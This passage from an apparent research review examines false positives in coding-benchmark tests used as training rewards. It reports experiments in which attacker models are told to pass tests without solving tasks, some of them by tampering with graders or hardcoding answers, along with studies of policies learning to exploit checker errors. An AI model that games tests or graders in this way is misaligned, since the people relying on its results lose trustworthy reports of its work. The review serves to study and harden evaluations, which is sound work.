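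Finally, the static rate may be too high because it counts some correct programs as wrong. For example, roughly half of Zhang's MBPP+ failures turned out not to be real bugs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* excluded 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The main cause was a comparison function that raised errors on very large numbers. If only half of the programs that an audit counts as wrong have real bugs, training could double the true share without exceeding the reported figure. To compare rates before and after training, an audit therefore needs to check the labels the same way both times.

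## Searching for accepted wrong programs with an attacker model

Running a test suite on a pool shows how it treats programs that someone has already collected. An attacker model is a model instructed to find new incorrect programs that pass a task's tests. This search produces a task-level rate. It doesn't estimate the false-positive rate, because the attacker submits only programs selected as likely to pass.

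### Why the rate depends on the attacker

Every finite test suite accepts some wrong programs, so an attacker with unlimited skill and time would succeed on every task. A rate below 100% therefore describes the attacker as well as the tests. Let sᵢ be the chance that one attempt on task i finds an accepted wrong program. With k independent attempts per task,

expected task-level rate = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − sᵢ)^k

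Suppose this chance is 60% on half of the tasks and 2% on the other half. The expected rate is 31% with one attempt, 50% with three and 59% with ten. Growth slows near 60% because the attacker has by then succeeded on nearly all of the easier tasks.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much an attack's success depends on the attacker model and the information it has. Three models each attacked the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks three times under each condition. An attempt succeeded if it earned the target reward and a model judge confirmed that it had not solved the task. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

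| Attacker | No help | Given known exploits as hints | Shown the grading code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% / 37.3% | 23.2% / 46.1% | 83.3% / 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% / 68.6% | 88.2% / 99.0% | 82.4% / 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% / 87.3% | 95.4% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% |

The rates for one set of tasks range from 23% to 100%. Gemini had the lowest rate without help, but when it could read the grading code, its rate was higher than the unaided rates of both other models.

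Some of these attacks interfere with the grading instead of producing a wrong result that the tests miss. When Zeng and colleagues moved the grading to a separate environment that receives only the task's outputs, the share of tasks that Opus 5 could exploit without help fell from 87.3% to 47.1%. An attack rate for tasks of this kind is weak evidence about the tests themselves unless we know whether the attacker could reach the grader.

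Attackers that can read the grading code can also find weaknesses that attackers without it almost never find. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that rewards fast programs. Attackers that had read the grading code found one way to get a false speed measurement on two occasions, while 49 attempts without the code never found it.

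### Rajan's attack on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks

Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset, which come from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django, and dropped one whose reference patch didn't work in the test setup. For each remaining task, Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, marked as the fix to avoid. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the 127 patches that the model rated at least 7 out of 10 for confidence, and 25 of them passed.

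Rajan then compared the passing patches with the reference patch, first by text and then by running both on the same inputs. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated the attack three times with the excerpt from the reference patch and three times without it. The last two rows of the table give averages over the three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
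|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, no excerpt | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Changing the attacker while keeping the same tests raised the main rate from 22.4% to 57.8%. The three runs of Sonnet 5.5 exposed 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, and 35 in total. Rajan's counts imply that 21 tasks were exposed in all three runs, eight in two and six in only one. If every task had been equally easy to exploit, three independent runs would have exposed about 45. So the tasks differ a great deal in how easy they are to exploit, and a fourth run would probably add only about two more.

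The 57.8% figure is an imprecise estimate for the benchmark, even though the runs agree closely. The standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points measures only how much the result varies when the same model attacks the same tasks again. With 28 of 49 tasks exposed, the exact 95% interval for similar tasks is about 42% to 71%. The tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Some patches that differ from the reference are not clearly wrong. In one Django issue, an empty list of fields should produce an empty result. The reference patch does this for any empty collection, while the attacker's patch does it only for an empty list, the case the issue names. Other patches are plainly wrong, such as one that returns the same stored value for every input of a certain type. A reading of Sonnet 4's passing patches confirmed plainly wrong ones on eight tasks (16.3%). Nobody read the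 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the 57.8% figure is less safe to quote than the 21.8%, which covers only inputs that the issue describes. The lower figure does, however, leave out patches that break unrelated behaviour.

Of the three main rates, 32.0% is the most relevant to training, because a policy isn't given the reference patch. It may still be too high an estimate for training, since the attacker was given the fail-to-pass tests, which are normally hidden from a policy.

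### When the attack is the correct fix

A model told to cheat sometimes solves the task. Without the excerpt, 28 of the 91 passing patches from Sonnet 5.5 (31%) matched the reference patch apart from spacing, comments and similar details, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) with the excerpt. The attacker described one of its patches as the "minimal true fix". Rajan points out that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the fix itself. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes, since the benchmark is public.

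An audit that counts every passing patch as an exploit would therefore overstate the exploit rate. For Sonnet 4, it would report 28.6% instead of 22.4%, because for three of the 14 tasks with a passing patch, only the reference fix passed. For Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt, it would report 49.0% instead of 32.0%.

Comparing a patch's text with the reference takes almost no effort, but it isn't enough. It found that five of Sonnet 4's 25 passing patches matched the reference. Running the other 20 showed that two more behaved like the reference on every input tried, although their code looked different. Running the patches requires saving them in full. In a smaller attack on R2E-Gym, Rajan had saved only excerpts of the attacker's files, so the number of tasks that accepted a wrong patch could only be narrowed to between two and four of 16.

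Many terminal tasks ask for a change to a whole system instead of a patch, so auditors often use a model judge to recognise honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues had three models attack 1,968 such tasks without seeing the grading code. The judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as exploits, across 323 tasks (16%). The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no mistakes. Even if those tasks were a random sample, the judge could be wrong on up to about 7% of the flagged tasks.

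### Attacks on repaired benchmarks

Repairing a benchmark doesn't necessarily make its tests reject more wrong programs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of a benchmark with 731 repository tasks. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers reviewed tasks that automated audits had flagged. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

Rajan attacked a sample of the repaired tasks and three other benchmarks released in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 usually made two attempts per task, one with only the information an ordinary agent gets and one after also seeing the tests. An attack counted only if its result failed a new test or a corrected grader that the reference solution passed.

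| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks exploited | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) | 15% to 32% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) | 4% to 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) | 0.4% to 11% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) | 0% to 8% |

In one accepted patch for SWE-bench Pro V2, a security option rejects only the two dangerous arguments that the tests use. In an accepted patch for DeepSWE, only the process that encoded the data can decode it. On another 35 of the 100 SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks, an attack passed but Rajan could not determine whether the patch was wrong. If all of those patches were wrong, the rate would be 58%. None of these rates is comparable with the 57.8% from SWE-bench Verified, which counts any patch whose behaviour differs from the reference.

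The design of the SWE-bench Pro repair probably explains much of the 23%. Most of the repairs dealt with tasks that could reject correct work. Of these, 228 concerned the grading setup, and 119 added requirements that the tests enforced but the instructions never stated. One of the two final audits examined only failed attempts, so it could not reveal a wrong patch that had passed. The other looked for untested behaviour, but without running any code. When engineers confirmed that a task's tests were too weak, they usually discarded the task instead of writing new tests. Dan and colleagues list 33 such tasks as discarded and one as repaired. The last check confirmed that each reference patch passes and an empty patch fails, but it did not test partly correct patches.

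Dan and colleagues report that the best system solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks. Rajan's attack shows that wrong patches could contribute to such a score, but not how many do. Finding out requires checking the system's submitted patches, as in the earlier comparisons with reference patches.

Attackers that had not read the grader never succeeded on either terminal benchmark. Rajan also gave an agent up to an hour per task on Terminal-Bench-Science and told it to try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests. It succeeded on none of the 61 tasks it finished, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 6%. But four of those tasks had the loose graders described earlier, so even a long attack that fails doesn't show that the grading is sound.

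### Why high scores on flagged tasks do not validate an audit

Rajan compared pass rates on flagged tasks and other tasks across 134 submissions to SWE-bench and found that the gap mostly reflects something other than weak tests. A large gap on a public leaderboard is therefore not enough to confirm that the flagged tasks have weak tests, even though models should pass weakly tested tasks more often.

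Models passed the 28 tasks flagged in the first Sonnet 5.5 run 63.5% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the other 21. Comparing only tasks that people had rated equally difficult reduced the gap to 28.6 percentage points, and 130 of the 134 submissions showed a gap in the same direction. Every submission attempted the same 49 tasks, so these 130 results aren't independent evidence. If the flagged tasks happen to be easy, nearly all submissions will do better on them.

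The gap should be compared with the gaps in other sets of tasks, so Rajan drew 2,000 random sets with the same mix of difficulty ratings and counted how often their gap was at least as large. A second comparison also matched the sets on whether Sonnet 5.5 had passed each task at all, with or without a wrong patch.

| Flagged tasks | Gap, percentage points | Random sets with as large a gap, matched on difficulty | Also matched on whether the attacker passed |
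|---|---|---|---|
| 14 that Sonnet 4 passed, unchecked | 14.1 | 8% | – |
| 11 of those, after the check | 7.6 | 25% | 50% |
| 32 that Sonnet 5.5 passed, unchecked | 27.1 | 0.1% | – |
| 28 of those, after the check | 28.6 | under 0.1% | 9% |
| 29 confirmed in at least two of three runs | 30.9 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The gap for the 28 tasks looks very convincing only when the random sets are matched on difficulty alone. The 32 tasks that the attacker passed have nearly the same gap, even though it passed four of them without a confirmed exploit. Tasks that are easy to pass are easy for both honest and dishonest attempts. When the random sets are also matched on how easy the tasks are to pass, 9% of them show a gap as large as that of the 28 tasks.

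Combining the three runs gives somewhat better evidence that weak tests themselves raise scores. Only 1.4% of matched random sets show a gap as large as the one for the 29 tasks confirmed at least twice. However, 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker passed in some run were exploitable, so only four passable tasks without an exploit are left for comparison.

The first two rows show that an auditor who judged the lists by their correlation with scores would prefer the less accurate one. The unchecked list wrongly includes three tasks that Sonnet 4 had passed only with the correct fix, and removing them nearly halved the gap.

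### Fuzzing a checker before training

Searching for false positives doesn't require an attacker model. Ray used rules to generate answers for simple mathematics problems, tool calls and Python functions, then ran each answer through two checkers, one with deliberately planted bugs and one that was stricter. A wrong answer that only the buggy checker accepts points to a check it is missing.

Over ten runs, the buggy checkers accepted 83.2% of the wrong mathematics answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. Ray then repaired the checkers one step at a time. In the code example, the false-positive rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests. The strict checkers accepted none of the wrong answers, but Ray notes that this applies only to the generated cases.

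The high rates are not typical of real checkers, because Ray planted the bugs and wrote rules to trigger them. In a more informative test on existing software, the answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the expected value but didn't present it as the final answer in the way Ray's rules require. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers. These acceptances are errors only if the task requires a clearly marked final answer.

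Ray also counted how many tries a simple search needed to find an accepted wrong answer. With the buggy checkers, it needed at most two tries in 94 of 100 searches on mathematics and 98 of 100 on tool calls, and never more than four. This is roughly what one would expect when most wrong answers pass. Rules like these take little compute and are repeatable, so they suit a first check before training. They can't measure how often a policy would produce such answers, and Ray doesn't claim they do.

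### What to report with an attack rate

A reader needs five details to interpret an attack rate. For the 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, they are:

- Attacker: Claude Sonnet 5.5, instructed to pass the tests without solving the issue.
- Information: the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch.
- Attempts: up to three patches per task in each run, leaving out those that the attacker rated below 7 out of 10.
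- Repeated runs: three, which exposed 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, and 35 in total.
- Confirmation rule: the patch passes the tests and behaves differently from the reference on at least one input.

The rule for confirming that an accepted program is wrong deserves as much attention as the attacker, because it changes the measured rate. For the same Sonnet 4 patches, the rate is 28.6% if every passing patch counts, 22.4% if the patch must differ from the reference, 16.3% if a reader must agree that it is wrong, and 8.2% if it must differ on an input that the issue describes.

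The number of exploitable tasks can also depend on how tasks are counted. Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues each report an audit with 3,632 successful attacks on five terminal benchmarks. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhong and colleagues count 13 as exploitable, and Zeng and colleagues count 47. Zhong and colleagues counted a task only once if it appeared in several benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference.

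### Why attack success is not a forecast

A successful attack shows that the tests accept a particular wrong program, but not how often a policy would write it. On the second-largest-number task, an attacker that sees the tests could hardcode the two answers, while a policy that can't see them is far more likely to write `sorted(l)[-2]`. Both programs show that the suite has gaps, but only the second is likely to earn rewards in training. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that a persistent false positive is exploitable only if the policy can reach whatever triggers it.

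Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with language models that judge answers to mathematics problems. They studied 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they defined its exposure as

exposure = how often the starting policy writes it × how often the judge accepts it

multiplied by the number of answers per training step. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy learned to exploit the judge, the first kind of answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure. It was the one that the judge accepted most often in only six. Someone who had merely attacked the judge would therefore have picked the wrong weakness half the time.

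Before the experiment, the researchers had to make these answers more common by adding them to the policy's earlier training. Without this step, only 19 of 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds, and the policy did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps. The result comes from one small model and judges that read answers, so it may not carry over exactly to test suites.

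How often the policy cheats at the start isn't enough to predict the outcome either. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. Some policies that cheated more before training took longer to reach cheating on half of their attempts. The order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the learning rate changed the timing, and repeated runs of the same recipe differed.

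A failed attack can be just as misleading, because training may involve far more attempts than the attacker made, and the policy making them keeps changing. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that repairs made before training miss weaknesses that appear only as the policy improves. They propose repairing the tests during training instead.

Sampling a particular policy is a better way to learn where it will receive undeserved rewards than attacking the tests with another model. Zhang's static audit of MBPP sampled the policy, and the tasks with the highest share of wrong programs among those that passed were mostly the ones that later rewarded false positives during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Zhang says such an audit measures "exposure, not final damage".

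## Tracking accepted wrong programs during training

A static audit can show which tasks are likely to reward wrong code, but not whether a policy will write more of it as training goes on. That requires measurements from the training run. Two studies from 2026 did this with ordinary test suites, and both found little change, but their runs were short.

### A protocol for a training run

The measurement has five steps:

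1. Keep a stronger check out of the reward. If its verdicts affect the reward, the policy can learn to pass it with wrong programs too.
2. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), sample the same number of programs for the same training tasks. The programs written during training cost nothing extra, but each training step covers only a few tasks, so the mix of tasks keeps changing.
3. For each task, count the correct programs that passed, the wrong programs that passed and the wrong programs that failed. These counts give both the false-positive rate and the wrong share of passes.
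4. Sample the untrained model in the same way, and label its programs by the same rules.
5. If another run trained on stronger tests, re-grade each run's programs under the other run's tests.

The last step separates a change in the tests from a change in the policy. The table shows invented pass rates for two runs.

| Programs from | Pass the original tests | Pass the stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
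| Run rewarded by the original tests | 70% | 57% |
| Run rewarded by the stronger tests | 70% | 58% |

The training logs would show a reward of 70% for the first run and 58% for the second, which was graded with stronger tests. The first run's programs would have scored 57% on those tests, so the second policy is one point better on them. The 12-point drop in reward therefore comes from the grading.

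### Zhang's experiment on MBPP

In July 2026, Zhang published an experiment comparing two sets of training runs that differed only in the tests used to compute the reward. One set used the original MBPP tests, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+. Each set had five 400-step runs with different random seeds, all on the same 250 MBPP tasks. The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and Zhang repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the questions and decision rules before collecting the data.

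The extra tests have defects, so a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones is only a suspected false positive. Zhang's label audit found real bugs in 45% to 63% of these suspected false positives, depending on the model.

The static audit predicted well where these programs would earn rewards. The rank correlation was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama, and adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the Qwen figure. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of Qwen's rewarded programs were suspected false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

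The runs trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the runs trained on the extra tests, but this was because the grading was easier, not because the models were more capable. Zhang used the extra tests to grade both sets of runs on 292 MBPP and HumanEval tasks that neither had trained on. The runs trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 points higher.

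Zhang decided in advance to treat a gap of less than 1.5 points as harmless. This margin is generous, because training improved scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. The weak tests did little damage, but a gap of 0.74 points would still be about a third of the average improvement.

The share of rewarded programs that were suspected false positives also stayed flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Both figures are close to the 15.3% in the static audit.

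### Selected or learned?

Zhang concludes that the tests selected mistakes the models already made, and that training did not teach the models to exploit the tests. The best evidence comes from new programs that Zhang sampled from the untrained models, on tasks where the original tests had rewarded 11 recurring errors. Averaged over the three models, nine of the 11 errors were at least as common among suspected false positives before training as after it. Pooling all the samples instead reduces the count to seven.

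The rewarded mistakes also didn't converge on one program. On the task with the largest recurring error, the 55 programs with a confirmed bug were all different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. For DeepSeek and Llama, Zhang compared the probabilities the models gave to suspected false positives and to correct programs of similar length, and found no detectable sign that training had favoured the suspected false positives.

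Training still rewarded wrong code directly. In 11.9% of Qwen's groups with at least one passing program, 13.7% of DeepSeek's and 13.9% of Llama's, every program that passed was a suspected false positive. In such a group, GRPO gives positive advantage only to suspected false positives. On tasks where every passing program in the static audit had been a suspected false positive, only 14.9% of the groups with both passes and failures contained a program that also passed the extra tests, compared with 98.8% on tasks where the audit had found no suspected false positives.

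The wrong share can stay flat even while a policy learns to pass weak tests more often, as in the earlier reweighting example. A flat share therefore suggests that the policy is not increasingly favoring accepted wrong programs over correct ones, but it may still be exploiting the tests in other ways.

The false-positive rate can rise at the same time. Zhang tracked a different measure, the share of passing programs that were wrong. The pass rate on the original tests rose in all 15 runs that used them. If it rose from 55% to 65% while 15% of passing programs were wrong throughout, and the tests rejected no correct programs, the false-positive rate would have risen from 15.5% to 21.8%.

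Each task also received very little training. Zhang's counts imply that each run produced 16 programs per step, or 6,400 in total. Each task therefore got about 26 programs, in roughly three groups of eight, not many more than the 16 in the static audit. A rare mistake was unlikely to appear, and even less likely to earn repeated rewards.

Zhang later ran DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no increase in the share of groups where only suspected false positives passed. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps would probably have been detected. In the Llama runs, a rise of about four percentage points over the whole run would have been missed 63% of the time. Even in these longer runs, each task came up only about six times.

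### Training on repaired repository tests

Zhang and colleagues, who did not run the MBPP experiment, tested a larger model on repository tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks from SWE-Gym-Verified for 80 steps. A second set of runs used the same tasks in the same order, but added 493 tests across 143 of them. Each set had three seeds.

The additional tests came from the scripts that had exposed false positives in the untrained model's patches. Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if it accepted the reference patch and every other passing patch that was not a known false positive. They then split the passing patches from the ordinary training runs in half. They used one half to remove tests that seemed to reject correct patches, and the other to measure the remaining tests.

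The new tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the 143 tasks throughout training (18.9% in the second half). These rejections seem mostly justified, since both models that audited the patches judged 96.1% of the rejected ones incorrect.

The result was similar in a sample of 300 passing patches from all the tasks. By the rule that requires two model labels and a counterexample, 29.0% were false positives, compared with 26.1% of the untrained model's passing patches. Even if the 300 patches were independent, the 95% interval around 29.0% would run from about 24% to 34%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

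Interpreting the runs with the new tests required re-grading patches from the ordinary runs. Reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower in the runs with the new tests than in the ordinary runs. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from two of the ordinary runs, the reward for those patches fell by a similar amount, 13.2 and 14.5 points. The policies trained on the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the ordinary policies did. Removing the reward for wrong patches that the new tests reject therefore hardly changed how often the policy wrote them.

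One possible reason is that each task came up only two or three times, so the policy saw about 20 graded patches per task. Another is that a new test usually checks one particular behaviour of one project, so learning to pass it may not help with other tasks. A third is that the new tests left most of the incorrect rewards in place. They caught about a quarter of the false positives in the sample of 300, partly because just over half of those false positives were on tasks without any new tests.

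### Why held-out scores cannot settle the question

The new tests also made no detectable difference to scores on held-out tasks. The average score changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between seeds. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these scores can't show whether the policy writes fewer false positives, because the benchmarks' ordinary tests accept false positives too.

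Suppose two policies each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but ten of the first policy's passing patches are wrong, compared with two of the second's. The second policy has solved eight more tasks with the same score. If a policy stopped writing wrong patches that pass the tests but didn't replace them with correct ones, its score would fall.

The MBPP experiment partly avoids this problem because it graded held-out tasks with the extra tests. But a policy may learn a wrong program that passes one training task's tests. Even a perfect check on held-out tasks would miss that program, because it will never appear in answers to other tasks. The protocol therefore samples from the training tasks.

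Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, audited 17,861 repository tasks and found that 5,351 (30%) gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. They report that strengthening weak tests improved held-out scores while lowering success on the training tasks. Their result may differ from Zhang and colleagues' because they strengthened far more of their tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the repairs covered 4,889 tasks, but the comparison used single runs. That makes the gain uncertain, since three runs of the same recipe in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 54.9%, 55.6% and 61.6% on SWE-bench Pro.

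Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for contest problems. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards from either the original CodeContests tests or CodeContests+, then evaluated it on LiveCodeBench.

| LiveCodeBench problems | Solved after training on CodeContests | Solved after training on CodeContests+ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
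| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

Training with the better tests gave better results at every level, but this doesn't show that fewer false positives caused the gain. CodeContests+ also fixed thousands of problems whose original tests rejected nearly every correct program, so the policy could earn rewards where it almost never could before.

The choice of training problems is another confound. For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues used only problems on which the new tests had a TPR and a TNR of at least 90%. They say they used the same problems for both datasets, but selecting problems on which the new tests work well still favours those tests. They also report no repeated runs, so differences of one to three points could partly be due to chance.

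### Errors that a policy learns to trigger

False positives can do far more damage than they did in the two tracking studies. Egashira and colleagues added errors to an otherwise exact checker for sums of decimal numbers, so they knew which answers were correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly.

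| Wrong answers that the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| A random 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors reduced performance by at most about six points, while each systematic rule reduced it by at least 16. When the checker accepted answers close to the true value, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so the model had little to learn from.

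Two properties of the starting policy largely determined the damage. One was how often it already wrote the text that triggered the error. The other was what Egashira and colleagues call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A* over answers that contain t

Here A* is the advantage that an answer would receive from a perfect checker. If C(t) is positive, answers containing the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same question. C(t) therefore measures whether the triggering behaviour is associated with solving the task, not how much undeserved reward the behaviour receives.

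Egashira and colleagues tested this with 51 runs of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The table gives four examples.

| Phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

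The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The second phrase was about equally unhelpful but rarer, and it disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly without it. The last two tended to appear in correct answers, so they spread along with correct reasoning. But once every answer containing the phrase earned a reward, the reward provided little signal for further improvement.

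The error rate at the start predicted the outcome of training poorly. In one experiment, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version, but training went worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

These experiments differ from training on weak test suites because the same rule applied to every question, so a habit that earned undeserved reward on one question also did so on the rest. A gap in one MBPP suite often rewards a mistake specific to that task, such as `sorted(l)[-2]`, which wouldn't help on a task about brackets. The arithmetic models also trained on 128,000 answers per run, compared with 6,400 programs in the MBPP runs.

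Some mistakes carry over between tasks. If no suite in a collection has large inputs, a policy can earn rewards on every task for programs that are too slow. An audit should therefore group accepted wrong programs by type of mistake as well as by task. A mistake that each suite accepts only occasionally could be a serious problem if hundreds of suites accept it.

### Why random noise is easier to tolerate

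Studies of random errors are more reassuring, but their results don't carry over to fixed test suites. In the main experiment by Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B trained on MBPP while all the test results in a group flipped together with probability p. Ignoring penalties for badly formatted answers, such a flip reverses the sign of every advantage. The expected advantage is therefore

(1 − p)·A − p·A = (1 − 2p)·A

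With p at 20%, the average signal is 60% as strong as without noise, but it still points in the right direction.

The average validation reward stayed within one point of the noise-free 89.0% for noise rates up to 20%. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points, and Plesner and colleagues say that their results don't establish a general tolerance threshold. Flipping the verdicts on individual programs seemed to do more harm than flipping whole groups. At 10% noise, the best validation reward was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% without noise, although the 86.4% comes from only two runs.

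Even the noise-free runs used MBPP's original tests for both the reward and validation, so they probably rewarded many of the persistent false positives that Zhang studied. The validation scores couldn't reveal them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding random errors to a suite that already has systematic ones.

*Rate or Fate?* offers a theory of random errors based on

J = true positive rate − false-positive rate

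The theory predicts that a policy improves if J is positive, learns nothing useful if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. It treats both rates as fixed, but they change when a policy learns to trigger an error. In the experiment with "python", the checker accepted few wrong answers at first, so J was high and the theory would have predicted improvement. As the policy wrote "python" more often, the false-positive rate rose and J fell. J can therefore help describe how a checker performs on the policy's current programs, but its value before training does not reliably predict whether the policy will improve.

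The direction of the errors matters even when they are random. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code experiments in *Rate or Fate?*, runs with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### What short runs leave untested

In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, including the MBPP experiment, Gupta and Joshi found no direct measurement of how much static audits understate exploitable false positives in reinforcement learning. They recommend reporting a checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and end of training.

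The two tracking studies provide part of the missing evidence. In both, the share of passing programs that were wrong during training was close to the share for the untrained model. A static audit of the policy therefore estimated the overall share well in short runs, although the MBPP audit missed false positives on many individual tasks. The survey had found no training studies of this kind for coding agents, but the repository study appeared after it.

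Neither study shows what happens with larger models or much longer training. They also provide little evidence about model families other than Qwen, because two of their four models were versions of Qwen and the other two had at most 1.3 billion parameters. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy also used a Qwen model.

The most important untested condition is repeated training on the same tasks, which is already practical. To test their training software, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 160 repository tasks for more than 200 passes, with five attempts per task in each pass, or over 1,000 attempts per task in total. The two tracking studies made about 20 to 50. The reward eventually reached 95.8%, but this counts every patch that passed the tests, correct or not. Checking patches from the beginning and end of such a run against stronger tests would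 show whether repeated rewards make false positives more common.
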